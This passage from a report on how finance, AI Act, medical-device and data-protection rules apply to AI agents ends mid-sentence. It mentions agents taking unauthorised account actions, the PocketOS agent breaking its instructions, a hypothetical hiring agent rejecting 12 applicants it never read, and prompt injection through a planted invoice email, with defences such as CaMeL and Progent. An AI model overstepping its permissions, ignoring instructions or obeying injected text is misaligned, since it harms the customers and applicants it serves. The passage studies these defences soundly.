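A price-comparison website does the same thing every day, so the firm's lawyers can decide once whether it needs a licence. But an agent that compares prices may start making payments once someone connects it to a payment tool, and the firm may then be carrying on a regulated activity that no one considered in the original approval.

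### US rules and the borrowed card

US law mostly deals with consumer payments after something has gone wrong. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers out of a bank account. A consumer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50.

A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access. If a customer lends a debit card to a nephew to buy milk and he buys a television, the customer is fully liable under the official commentary. The customer remains liable for the nephew's transfers until they tell the bank that he no longer has permission.

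An AI agent with access to a customer's account looks a lot like the nephew. If the law treats it that way, every transfer it makes, even one the customer expressly forbade, counts as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. An agent that acts every few seconds may empty the account before the customer does so.

The comparison isn't exact, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. There are at least three ways to classify the agent's transfer:

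- The agent is the customer's tool, like a web browser. The customer then initiated the transfer, and it was authorised.
- The company that runs the agent initiated the transfer. Since the customer gave that company access, the nephew rule probably applies.
- A fraudster initiated the transfer by planting instructions for the agent to read. The customer might then have a claim, but the bank could reply that the agent sent the money using access that the customer had given it.

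The customer bears the loss under the first two readings and may bear it under the third. US rules can leave the customer paying for purchases nobody wanted. European rules can stop an agent from making purchases the customer does want.

To apply any of the three readings reliably, a bank must be able to distinguish an authorised agent from a thief's agent. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned in November that banks may be unable to confirm whether a customer has authorised an agent that is trying to use the customer's account, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. FedScoop mentions reports of agents from outside companies taking unauthorised actions in consumers' accounts.

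Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. If the invoice company were American, state commercial law would generally govern its bank transfers. When a bank follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the customer is usually liable for the payment even if nobody authorised it. The agent would have passed the procedure with the company's own credentials, so the company would most likely bear the loss.

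### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Well before language models could use tools, trading firms learned how much damage automated actions can do. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stock trader, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, set out the causes in an October 2013 order.

Knight used a program to split each customer order into smaller ones and send them to the market. The program still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function sent small orders until a counter showed that the market had filled the customer's order. If the customer wanted *N* shares and the *i*-th small order bought *f*ᵢ of them, it was supposed to stop when:

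*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ ≥ *N*

In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old function. If anything started that function again, it would keep sending orders no matter how many shares it had already bought.

In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers correctly handled orders that used that setting, but the same kind of order started the old function on the eighth.

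Knight turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Each small order could look ordinary by itself, because the fault was in the total. The counter had been the check that took earlier activity into account, but Knight had disconnected it seven years earlier.

Knight's human controls didn't help much. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. While the losses grew, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then started running the old function too.

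Knight's program was not an AI agent. It did not make choices or learn, and it failed because it did not respond to feedback. The case is still good evidence that automated actions can cause losses faster than people can diagnose the problem, and that hurried human intervention may make things worse.

### Rules for automated orders

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to a market. They need controls that prevent:

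- orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset limit on credit or capital, counting all orders together
- orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates.

The first kind of control requires a running total, so the rule already includes the type of check that SR 26-2 never mentions. The broker must also keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions, so a customer's trading program can't switch them off. This is close to Schneider's requirement that a monitored program be unable to change the monitor's stored facts.

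Knight had to comply with this rule in 2012, but the rule evidently didn't stop the firm from leaving its $2 million limit unconnected. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for violating the rule, in the agency's first case under it.

The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, a set of technical standards that has applied since 2018. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. This definition depends on what the software does, so it covers both a twenty-line formula and an AI agent that places orders, whether or not the agent counts as a model.

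RTS 6 requires a trading firm to test its algorithms before using them and again before any substantial update. The firm must limit how much a new algorithm can trade at first, set maximum order sizes and a maximum number of messages, and have monitoring systems that raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. Two other requirements are especially relevant to agents. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a preset number of times, the firm's system must disable it until a designated person turns it back on. The firm must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue.

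Circuit breakers protect the whole market. US exchanges halt all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they close for the day. The exchanges don't have to work out who or what caused the fall before they halt trading. They last used these halts in March 2020, when they stopped trading four times.

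#### What carries over to other agents

Much of this could work for agents outside trading, but trading orders are unusually easy to control. There are only a few kinds, mainly to buy, sell, change or cancel. They all come in a standard format and go to a venue that can refuse them.

| Trading control | Why it works for orders | How it would work for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on price and size | Every order has a quantity, and there is usually a market price for comparison | Works for payments, which the company can compare with purchase orders, but not for emails |
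| Limit on total exposure | The firm can add up its positions in one currency | Works for money paid out, but not for promises the agent makes by email |
| Limit on repeated actions | Software can count identical orders | Works for any tool call |
| Kill switch | The firm can cancel orders that haven't been filled | Stops further steps, but can't recall an email or a completed payment |
| Circuit breaker | Exchanges can all stop trading at once | A bank can hold a payment, but no single operator can also stop emails and database edits |

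Payments come closest to trading orders because they have an amount and a payee and pass through a bank that can stop them. Mondaq reports that UK firms can already delay payments they suspect are fraudulent by up to 72 hours. If a bank delayed the payment to the changed account in the invoice example, the clerk would have up to three days to phone the supplier.

Emails and edits are much harder to limit in the same way. Knight could have measured its position in dollars at any moment, though it failed to act on the figure. But if an agent has sent forty suppliers slightly different promises about delivery dates, no single figure measures how far it has gone wrong.

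Even in trading, stopping a program doesn't undo what it has already done. After Knight's program stopped, the firm still owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Likewise, if an invoice agent had changed a supplier's bank details, stopping it with a kill switch would leave the new details in the supplier's record, where a clerk could use them for the next payment.

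#### Agents that trade

AI agents that place orders already fall under trading rules, but those rules mostly apply to one firm at a time. Breeden worries that agents may respond to the same events in the same way and so make a falling market fall further. If 50 firms each have a limit of $20 million and their agents all sell at once, they can sell $1 billion of shares without any firm exceeding its limit.

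Circuit breakers would still halt a market that fell far enough, whatever the cause. Breeden wants to explore whether agents also need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents make them act as a herd. For now, she said, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

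Barr sees a similar risk in ordinary bank accounts, where agents acting quickly for their customers could speed up a bank run. Each customer may have properly authorised their agent to move money to a safer bank. Neither dynamic linking nor Regulation E would help, because those transfers would be valid.

### Do the rules need to mention agents?

The Bank of England has long described its rules as technology-agnostic, meaning that they don't usually require or forbid a particular technology. Breeden, a senior Bank official, said at Sintra that regulators must keep asking whether that is enough. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, and involving a person in every action is unlikely to be realistic. She concluded only that more sophisticated governance "may be needed", which doesn't change the Bank's policy.

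In 2025 the FCA said it didn't plan extra rules for AI. By July 2026 it was calling for tougher rules as agents spread in banking, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), and its October plans concern agents specifically.

The OCC still favours neutrality and tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Its comparison of the simple payment agent with the advanced drafting model supports this approach, because a rule that applied only to advanced AI would miss the simple agent that can move money. Technology-specific definitions also go out of date quickly and give firms a reason to argue about labels. SR 26-2 has this problem because its footnote makes a system's treatment depend on whether the bank calls it generative or agentic.

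Trading rules also support the OCC's side. RTS 6 applies without amendment to an agent that places orders, even though it wasn't written with language models in mind.

Payment rules are the best evidence for the other side. Dynamic linking appears neutral because the standards don't require any particular device or software. But they assume that the amount and the payee exist when the customer gives approval. That was a safe assumption when customers did their own shopping, but it fails when an agent shops for them, even though the rule never mentions who does the shopping. Regulators therefore can't tell from a rule's wording alone whether it is neutral. They have to test it on an agent, as in the coffee example.

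Legislators could fix such a rule without writing a special one for AI. They could let a customer authorise a series of payments up to a set total, to one type of shop and until a set date. That would cover an AI agent, a subscription or a relative shopping on the customer's behalf. The bank would need a way to check the type of shop and keep the running total, but it wouldn't need to know which of the three was making the purchase.

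## Do the EU AI Act, medical-device and data-protection rules still fit?

Dynamic linking fails in the coffee example because it fixes the details of a payment before the agent has chosen them. Other rules also fix something in advance. The EU AI Act requires a company to state what its system is for, and data-protection law requires an organisation to state why it is collecting someone's data. A US maker of medical devices can agree with its regulator how its software will change. An agent that picks its own steps can depart from what was stated or agreed without anyone updating it.

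### How the AI Act's concepts work together

The AI Act is modelled on product-safety law. The company that makes a high-risk product checks it before selling it, and someone has to check it again after a major change. Four provisions determine when this happens:

1. Article 3(1) defines an AI system. It infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It can have any level of autonomy and may adapt after deployment.
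2. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. If the purpose is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, the system is high-risk.
3. Article 43 requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. For recruitment and credit scoring, the provider does the check itself, without an outside examiner.
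4. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification, which makes a new assessment necessary.

The last definition has a logical structure:

substantial modification = unforeseen change AND (compliance affected OR purpose changed)

Suppose a bank uses a credit-scoring model. Correcting a spelling mistake on its screen is an unforeseen change, but it affects neither compliance nor purpose. Retraining the model is a foreseen change if the provider planned it in the original assessment. If the bank starts using the scores to choose tenants for its flats, the purpose has changed and the system needs a new assessment.

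The same concept appears in laws on physical products. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a change is substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Someone has to make such a change to a machine by hand, so there is usually a date for it and a person to ask about it.

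#### Which agents the high-risk rules cover

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", though it calls its views on agents preliminary. Osmond and Jego object that the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" misdescribes agents, because the change from a single output to a loop is a difference in structure, not degree. They may be right about the engineering, but the phrase is broad enough to include a system that runs in a loop.

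*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents meet the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system but aren't necessarily high-risk, and that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. It describes an agent that Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. The agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Running a shop isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the high-risk rules would not have applied.

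In the AI Act, EU legislators sorted systems by the subject of their work and the people it affects, and gave little weight to whether a system can act. Paying suppliers is not a high-risk use, so an invoice agent can change bank details and send £18,400 to a thief without being classed as high-risk. A model that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk even if it can only return a number.

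#### The postponed dates

The Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems applies from the same dates. Transparency rules for agents that interact with people have applied since 2 August 2026.

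Systems already in use on those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that begins using a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years. The agent might store many notes that alter how it ranks people, but these probably don't count as a change of design.

### An office agent takes on a hiring job

Suppose a software company sells an agent that reads email, edits documents and manages calendars. An employer advertises for a warehouse manager and receives 200 applications. Someone in its personnel department tells the agent to pick the ten best applicants and arrange interviews. The agent then does the following:

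1. It opens the applications, finds that 12 are scans it can't read, and skips them.
2. It summarises the other 188.
3. It ranks them against the advertisement.
4. It invites the top ten to interviews.
5. It sends rejections to the remaining 190, including the 12 it never read.

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. But the employer never bought or installed such software. An employee typed a sentence asking the company's office agent to sort CVs.

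#### Who is the provider?

Whether the software company counts as the provider of a high-risk system depends largely on how it described its product. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) treat high-risk uses as part of an agent's intended purpose if the company presents the agent as suitable for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. The company would then be the provider of a high-risk system, and should have assessed it for recruitment before selling it. An exclusion in the terms of service wouldn't help if the advertisements showed the agent sorting CVs.

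If the software company clearly rules out recruitment in all its material, the agent isn't high-risk as sold. Under Article 25(1), a company that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that used the agent for recruitment would therefore have to write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment for software it didn't build.

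The original provider normally has to help by supplying information, but Article 25(2) exempts it from handing over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer in this example would have to meet all of a provider's duties while knowing much less about the system than the original provider does.

It isn't even certain that the employer would have those duties. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specified, and a sentence typed into a chat window doesn't change the provider's documents. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose. If the hiring request is only misuse, there may be no provider of a high-risk system. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing agents' safety, discusses nearly the same case and concludes that there must be one. That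 would be sensible, but the Act doesn't guarantee it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the matter in practice.

The Commission's draft covers combinations of components that serve an *intended* high-risk purpose, so a general-purpose model doesn't become high-risk just because someone could build a hiring agent with it. *Boiling the Frog* overstates the draft's scope when it also suggests that all general-purpose models could fall into the high-risk category.

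Osmond and Jego think the division between providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) doesn't work for agents. Their example is a deployer that downloads an open model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The Act covers this case better than they suggest. A company that builds a system from someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of that system, while the model's developer is responsible for the model. The Act is harder to apply to the typed request, because nobody has built anything in that case.

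Other users have complained about the allocation of duties too. In July 2026, sixteen arbitration bodies, which administer private proceedings for settling disputes, told the Commission that its draft risked placing duties on the wrong actors, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*

#### What was assessed?

If the software company ruled out using the agent for recruitment, nobody assessed it for that use. If the company did assess the agent for recruitment, the result covers the agent with the model, tools and instructions it had at the time.

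Unlike per-step checks, the draft guidelines helpfully treat several components as one system when they jointly influence a decision about a person, and they explicitly extend this to agents that work through linked actions. Some small recruitment tasks are exempt from the high-risk rules because they are narrow or preparatory. The European Commission gives the example of a system that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications supplied by a recruiter. The exemption no longer applies if the same kind of system also evaluates CVs against the description and recommends applicants. The software company therefore couldn't treat reading, summarising and ranking as three separate, harmless tools.

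That settles what to assess but not how. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's measures of performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit agents poorly. For example, an accuracy figure for the ranking in step 3 would leave out the 12 applicants whom the agent dropped in step 1. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg want oversight to move towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates an agent's tools and any other agents. A tester looking at that layer in the hiring example would see that 200 applications came in and only 188 reached the ranking.

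#### Does a new tool count as a modification?

Now suppose the software company did assess its agent for ranking job applicants, with a person making the final choice. The following changes then occur:

| Change after the assessment | Foreseen? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer connects a calendar that the documentation lists | Yes | No |
| The software company switches to a newer language model | Only if it planned the switch | Yes, if it didn't plan the switch and compliance is affected |
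| The employer adds a tool that searches applicants' social media | No | Probably, because the agent now uses data that nobody assessed |
| The employer lets the agent send rejections by itself | No | Yes, because the purpose has changed |
| The agent stores a note to prefer applicants from one former employer | No | Unclear |

*Update Opacity* (2026) supports the fourth answer. It lists moving from decision support to automated decisions, and extending a medical system to a new group of patients, as changes of intended purpose. If the employer makes a substantial modification and the agent remains high-risk, the employer becomes the provider under Article 25.

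Adding a new tool is therefore not automatically a substantial modification. The software company can partly control whether it counts as one by listing the tools it expects customers to connect and assessing the agent with them. Listing "any tool" wouldn't help, because the company would then have to show that the agent meets the requirements with every tool. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* advises developers to review an agent's classification whenever its purpose, data access, tools or affected users change.

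The note in the last row is difficult because no person made the change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes adaptation that the provider anticipated, which isn't a substantial modification, from continued learning, which may be one. It describes gradual, unplanned drift in behaviour as the hardest case. It proposes treating the agent's running state as part of the versioned system, because otherwise nobody can measure whether a substantial modification has happened. Weekly tests with the current notes loaded, like those for the invoice agent, could at least show the provider when there was a change in behaviour to assess.

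### Logs, oversight and feedback loops

Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, argue that the AI Act classifies risks but provides no enforcement while an agent is running. They describe a "static guardrail problem", the assumption that a certified system will keep behaving well. The criticism is partly right, because the Act does not require software that blocks a forbidden action at the moment the agent tries it. But several of the Act's duties apply to systems in use, and the wording of some fits agents better than that of others.

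Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, so the drafters expected systems to change after sale. But the Article doesn't require entries to show how one step led to another. A log with 190 entries reading "not shortlisted" might look complete, but an applicant whose scan the agent skipped couldn't use it to find out what had happened.

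Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they should be aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't require people to approve every action, which is fortunate because reviewers did poorly in the approval experiments. But a stop button is little use if the agent sends 190 rejection emails in a few seconds. "Effectively" could be read more strictly, as requiring the provider to build in a delay before the emails go out.

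Reed and colleagues add that deployers must suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think it may present a risk. They say this duty is absolute, unlike most of a deployer's duties.

Article 15(4) already addresses feedback loops. High-risk systems must withstand errors in their environment, including those that arise from interaction with people and other systems. If a system continues to learn after sale, its provider must also eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. The hiring agent could create the kind of loop the article describes. Suppose it ranks applicants from one district too low, so the employer hires none of them. The next year, it reads the employer's records, finds no successful employees from that district and ranks applicants from there even lower.

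Its wording is less clear about other loops. The hiring agent's parameters stay fixed, so a provider could argue that the agent doesn't "continue to learn" even though its notes change what it does. Within a single task, a wrong summary at step 2 becomes the input to the ranking at step 3. The general duty to withstand errors probably covers that case, but the sentence on feedback loops may not.

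Critics tend to present all of these problems as evidence that the Act is unfit for agents. Some do come from its wording, but better practice or guidance could deal with others:

| Problem | Wording or application? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties don't cover the invoice agent | Wording, by choice | An amendment, since the Commission can add uses only within the Act's eight existing areas |
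| A typed request may not modify the intended purpose | Wording | A court ruling or an amendment, with the Article 25 guidelines as a stopgap |
| Stored notes may not count as continued learning | Wording | The same |
| A provider doesn't know which tools customers will connect | Application | A list of assessed tools |
| Logs may not link an agent's steps | Application | Technical standards |
| A person can't stop the agent in time | Application | Delays and limits on its actions |

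Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and an orderly division of responsibility between companies, and that agents strain all these assumptions at once. The hiring example supports this, although the strain varies a great deal between agents. The office agent fits the Act badly, but an agent that its provider sells for recruitment, with a fixed set of tools and no memory, fits it about as well as older CV-sorting software does.

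### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The AI Act also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider planned and documented in its first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, has developed a similar idea in more detail.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning, so it might find disease in a photograph of an eye in March and not find it in the same photograph in June. The AI devices the FDA had authorised by then were generally locked.

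Reviewing every significant update to an adaptive device would be slow. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device itself. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 describes a plan with three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
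- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

Suppose a device detects diabetic eye disease in photographs, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it four times a year as clinics buy new cameras. Its plan might allow a new set of parameters, θ, only if the device passes a test on 2,000 photographs that it has never seen:

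sensitivity(θ) ≥ 87% and specificity(θ) ≥ 90%

Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the device detects, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it clears. The FDA can approve today the test that next June's version must pass, even though it can't examine that version yet.

This works for planned retraining because the manufacturer chooses when to retrain and can test each version before releasing it. The photographs also don't change with the version, so the manufacturer can test the old and new versions on the same ones.

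Now suppose a clinic uses an agent that reads the photograph, orders a second scan if necessary, books an appointment and writes to the patient's doctor. When the scanner is fully booked, the agent changes its approach between one action and the next. The manufacturer can't run 2,000 tests in that time, and it can't describe the change in any detail in advance, because the agent works out the new approach from what the booking system returns.

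The distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms doesn't sort agents well either. An agent with fixed parameters, no stored notes and no randomness counts as locked under the 2019 definition, yet it adapts within every task. Another agent with fixed parameters might not count as locked, just because its language model picks words with some randomness. The FDA can use the definition to tell whether an agent's policy changes over time, but the definition is of very little use for predicting what the policy will do in a clinic.

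A plan could still cover parts of the agent. For example, the manufacturer might specify that it will update the language model twice a year or connect the agent to any of three named booking systems, testing each change on 500 simulated tasks first. The device has to keep its intended use, so a plan couldn't let an eye-screening agent start adjusting patients' insulin. The plan would control only which versions reach the clinic, not what an approved version does there, such as which appointments it cancels.

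US law also divides the agent's trajectory in a way that the Commission's draft doesn't. Software for administrative support, including scheduling, falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so booking the appointment usually isn't a device function, while reading the photograph is. The FDA can consider how an administrative function affects the medical one, but it doesn't normally review the administrative function on its own. Yet the patient may lose their sight if the agent correctly detects serious disease and then books the appointment for the wrong year.

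### Which step is the decision?

Data-protection law already applies to the hiring agent, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

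The European Commission's draft guidelines state that adding a person doesn't change whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act, because this doesn't change what the system is for. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, doesn't apply when a person really makes the decision. If the personnel officer had carefully read all 200 applications, the agent would still be high-risk, but Article 22 wouldn't apply.

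#### The SCHUFA judgment

Organisations used to be able to argue that Article 22 of the GDPR didn't apply to them because someone else had made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a low score for an applicant, and the bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score.

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA, the company that produced the score, could give.

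SCHUFA's scoring was an input-output system followed by one human step, so the court had only two steps to consider as the decision. An agent's trajectory has more. Darapaneni and colleagues make a useful start by separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the hiring example, 190 people didn't get an interview, yet no step looks like a decision. The ranking in step 3 looks like a recommendation, and the emails in steps 4 and 5 look like execution.

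The judgment suggests looking for the step on which the outcome strongly depends. For an applicant ranked 140th, that step is the ranking. If the officer had checked the top ten before the agent invited them, there would have been real human involvement for those ten, but not for the applicant in 140th place, whose file the officer never opened.

The 12 people who sent scans lost their chance of an interview at step 1, when the agent skipped their unreadable files. Ten of the 200 applicants got interviews, so that chance was one in twenty on average. The GDPR's recitals, which explain its aims, mention online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. A court could reasonably conclude that the agent rejected these applicants when it skipped their files, even though people wouldn't normally call skipping an unreadable file a decision about a person.

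An employer could look for such steps by changing one at a time, for example by supplying readable copies of the scans or shuffling the ranking, and rerunning the rest of the task in a simulation. If the change alters who gets an interview and no later step corrects it, the changed step belongs on the list of possible decisions. This takes more work than the SCHUFA case required, and the result can differ between two people in the same batch.

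#### Responsibility without finding the step

The employer remains responsible even if it can't find the decisive step. Reed and colleagues explain that the GDPR holds the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data, responsible for outcomes. Choosing to use an agent is part of determining how to process the data, so the agent's autonomy is no defence. After an automated system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, the Dutch tax authority similarly argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data-protection authority rejected this argument.

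Reed and colleagues doubt that the duty is as absolute in practice as it is on paper. Regulators publish guidance and tend to be lenient with organisations that follow it, which brings the standard closer to due diligence. They also see an incentive to monitor less, because careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against the organisation, while an organisation that monitors very little can claim it didn't know. The AI Act's logging duty should make that claim harder to sustain for high-risk agents, but not for the invoice agent.

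#### The UK's changes

The UK inherited Article 22 and has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations can now make most such decisions if they have a lawful basis. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

A British employer could therefore let the hiring agent reject 190 people and review only the cases of those who object. If one in ten objected and each review took 15 minutes, the officer would spend just under five hours on them, compared with 50 hours to review all 200 applications at the same pace. But this relies on applicants to notice mistakes, and the 12 whose files the agent skipped would have no particular reason to suspect one.

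Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or trade union membership. Software with fixed fields can leave such data out. An agent that reads free text may come across a mention of an applicant's illness mid-task. If it uses that information in the ranking, the employer needs a stronger justification than before.

### Purpose limitation

The GDPR also restricts what an organisation does with personal data before making any decision. Under Article 5, the organisation must collect the data for specified, explicit purposes and not later use it in ways incompatible with them. It should also process no more data than it needs.

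Suppose one of the 200 applicants already works for the employer. While looking for applications in the mailbox, the agent finds last year's emails about that person's sick leave and uses them in its summary. The employer collected that information to manage sick leave and wouldn't normally be entitled to use it to judge a job application, even though the agent had permission to read every email in the mailbox.

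Osmond and Jego report that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, warned in its early work on agents in 2026 about agents whose purposes are "too wide", agents with access to more personal data than they need, and a rapid increase in automated decisions. An instruction to "help the personnel department" sets a purpose so wide that almost any use of staff data might seem to serve it.

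Osmond and Jego reply that an agent's purpose can't be too wide by itself, since its instructions and tools strictly limit what it does. If it reads too much, they argue, a developer gave it too much access. They are right that the remedy is to limit access, but they rely too much on instructions. The PocketOS agent broke its written instructions, and instructions can also be vague.

Permissions are more reliable, and here they could solve most of the problem. The employer could put the 200 applications in a separate folder and let the agent send email but read nothing outside that folder. The agent then couldn't find the messages about sick leave. But the employer has to know what the job is before setting up the folder, and people buy general-purpose agents partly to avoid preparing each job this way.

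## Which controls work on sequences of actions?

The separate folder for job applications is a control on whole sequences. The hiring agent can't use emails it can't open, no matter how many steps it takes or in what order. In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder gave this idea its usual name, the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its job requires. The principle is difficult to apply to an agent because the agent's job changes from one task to the next.

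### Permission for one task

A company can deal with this by issuing separate permissions for each task. When the invoice for £18,400 arrives, an ordinary program finds the purchase order and creates a token. The token lets the agent pay up to £18,400 for that order, to the account on file that morning, and it expires after ten minutes. If the agent then saves the thief's account number on the supplier's record, it still can't pay the thief, because the token only allows payment to the old account.

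This works like Hardy's capability with an expiry date. It makes it reasonable again to assume that a company can list in advance all the access a system needs, because the list now has to cover only one invoice.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar control, which checks each tool call and its arguments against rules for the task. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks, the control cut the share of successful attacks from 41% to about 2%.

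Many firms aren't ready to do this. In April 2026 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the country's banks, found that banks had not yet adapted their identity and access management systems for AI agents, according to KPMG (2026).

The main difficulty is deciding which permissions each task needs. If the agent requests its own permissions after reading the thief's email, the thief can influence which ones it requests. A fixed program avoids that problem but handles only the cases its developers foresaw. For example, an emergency plumber's bill has no purchase order, so the program issues no token and a clerk has to process the payment. If 5% of the company's 400 daily invoices are exceptions like this, clerks have to handle 20 a day.

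### Limits that several agents share

Tokens that each cover one task don't limit the total across tasks, so the company also needs checks based on earlier actions as well as the current one, like those for segregation of duties and daily spending. These checks can work even when an error doesn't show up in any single item.

The stored total has to cover every agent that spends the company's money. Suppose the daily ceiling is £700,000 and the agents have already paid out £695,000. Two agents each ask to pay £4,000 at the same moment. If the check reads the total for both before updating it, both payments pass and the total reaches £703,000. Banks solved this problem for cash machines long ago. To prevent it here, the check has to reserve the first £4,000 before it considers the second request, and release the money if the payment fails.

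The checks take little time to run. *AgentSpec*, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, describes a small language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent works. The rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by programming agents and added only milliseconds of delay. Thinking of the rules is harder. When a language model wrote them for simulated robots, they caught only 71% of the dangerous cases.

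### Keeping outside text away from the plan

Neither tokens nor totals stop a stranger's email from changing what the agent tries to do. In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a design for that problem, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the agent's work between two language models and an ordinary program. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

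1. A planning model reads the company's instruction but never the email. It writes a short program that opens the email, extracts the order number, amount and account, looks up the order, and pays if everything matches.
2. A second model reads the email and fills in those fields. It has no tools, so it can't carry out an instruction hidden in the email.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources. The account number gets the label "outside email".
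4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy, which might forbid saving bank details from an outside email until a clerk has confirmed them.

Labels pass from one value to the next. If the program calculates *z* from *x* and *y*, then:

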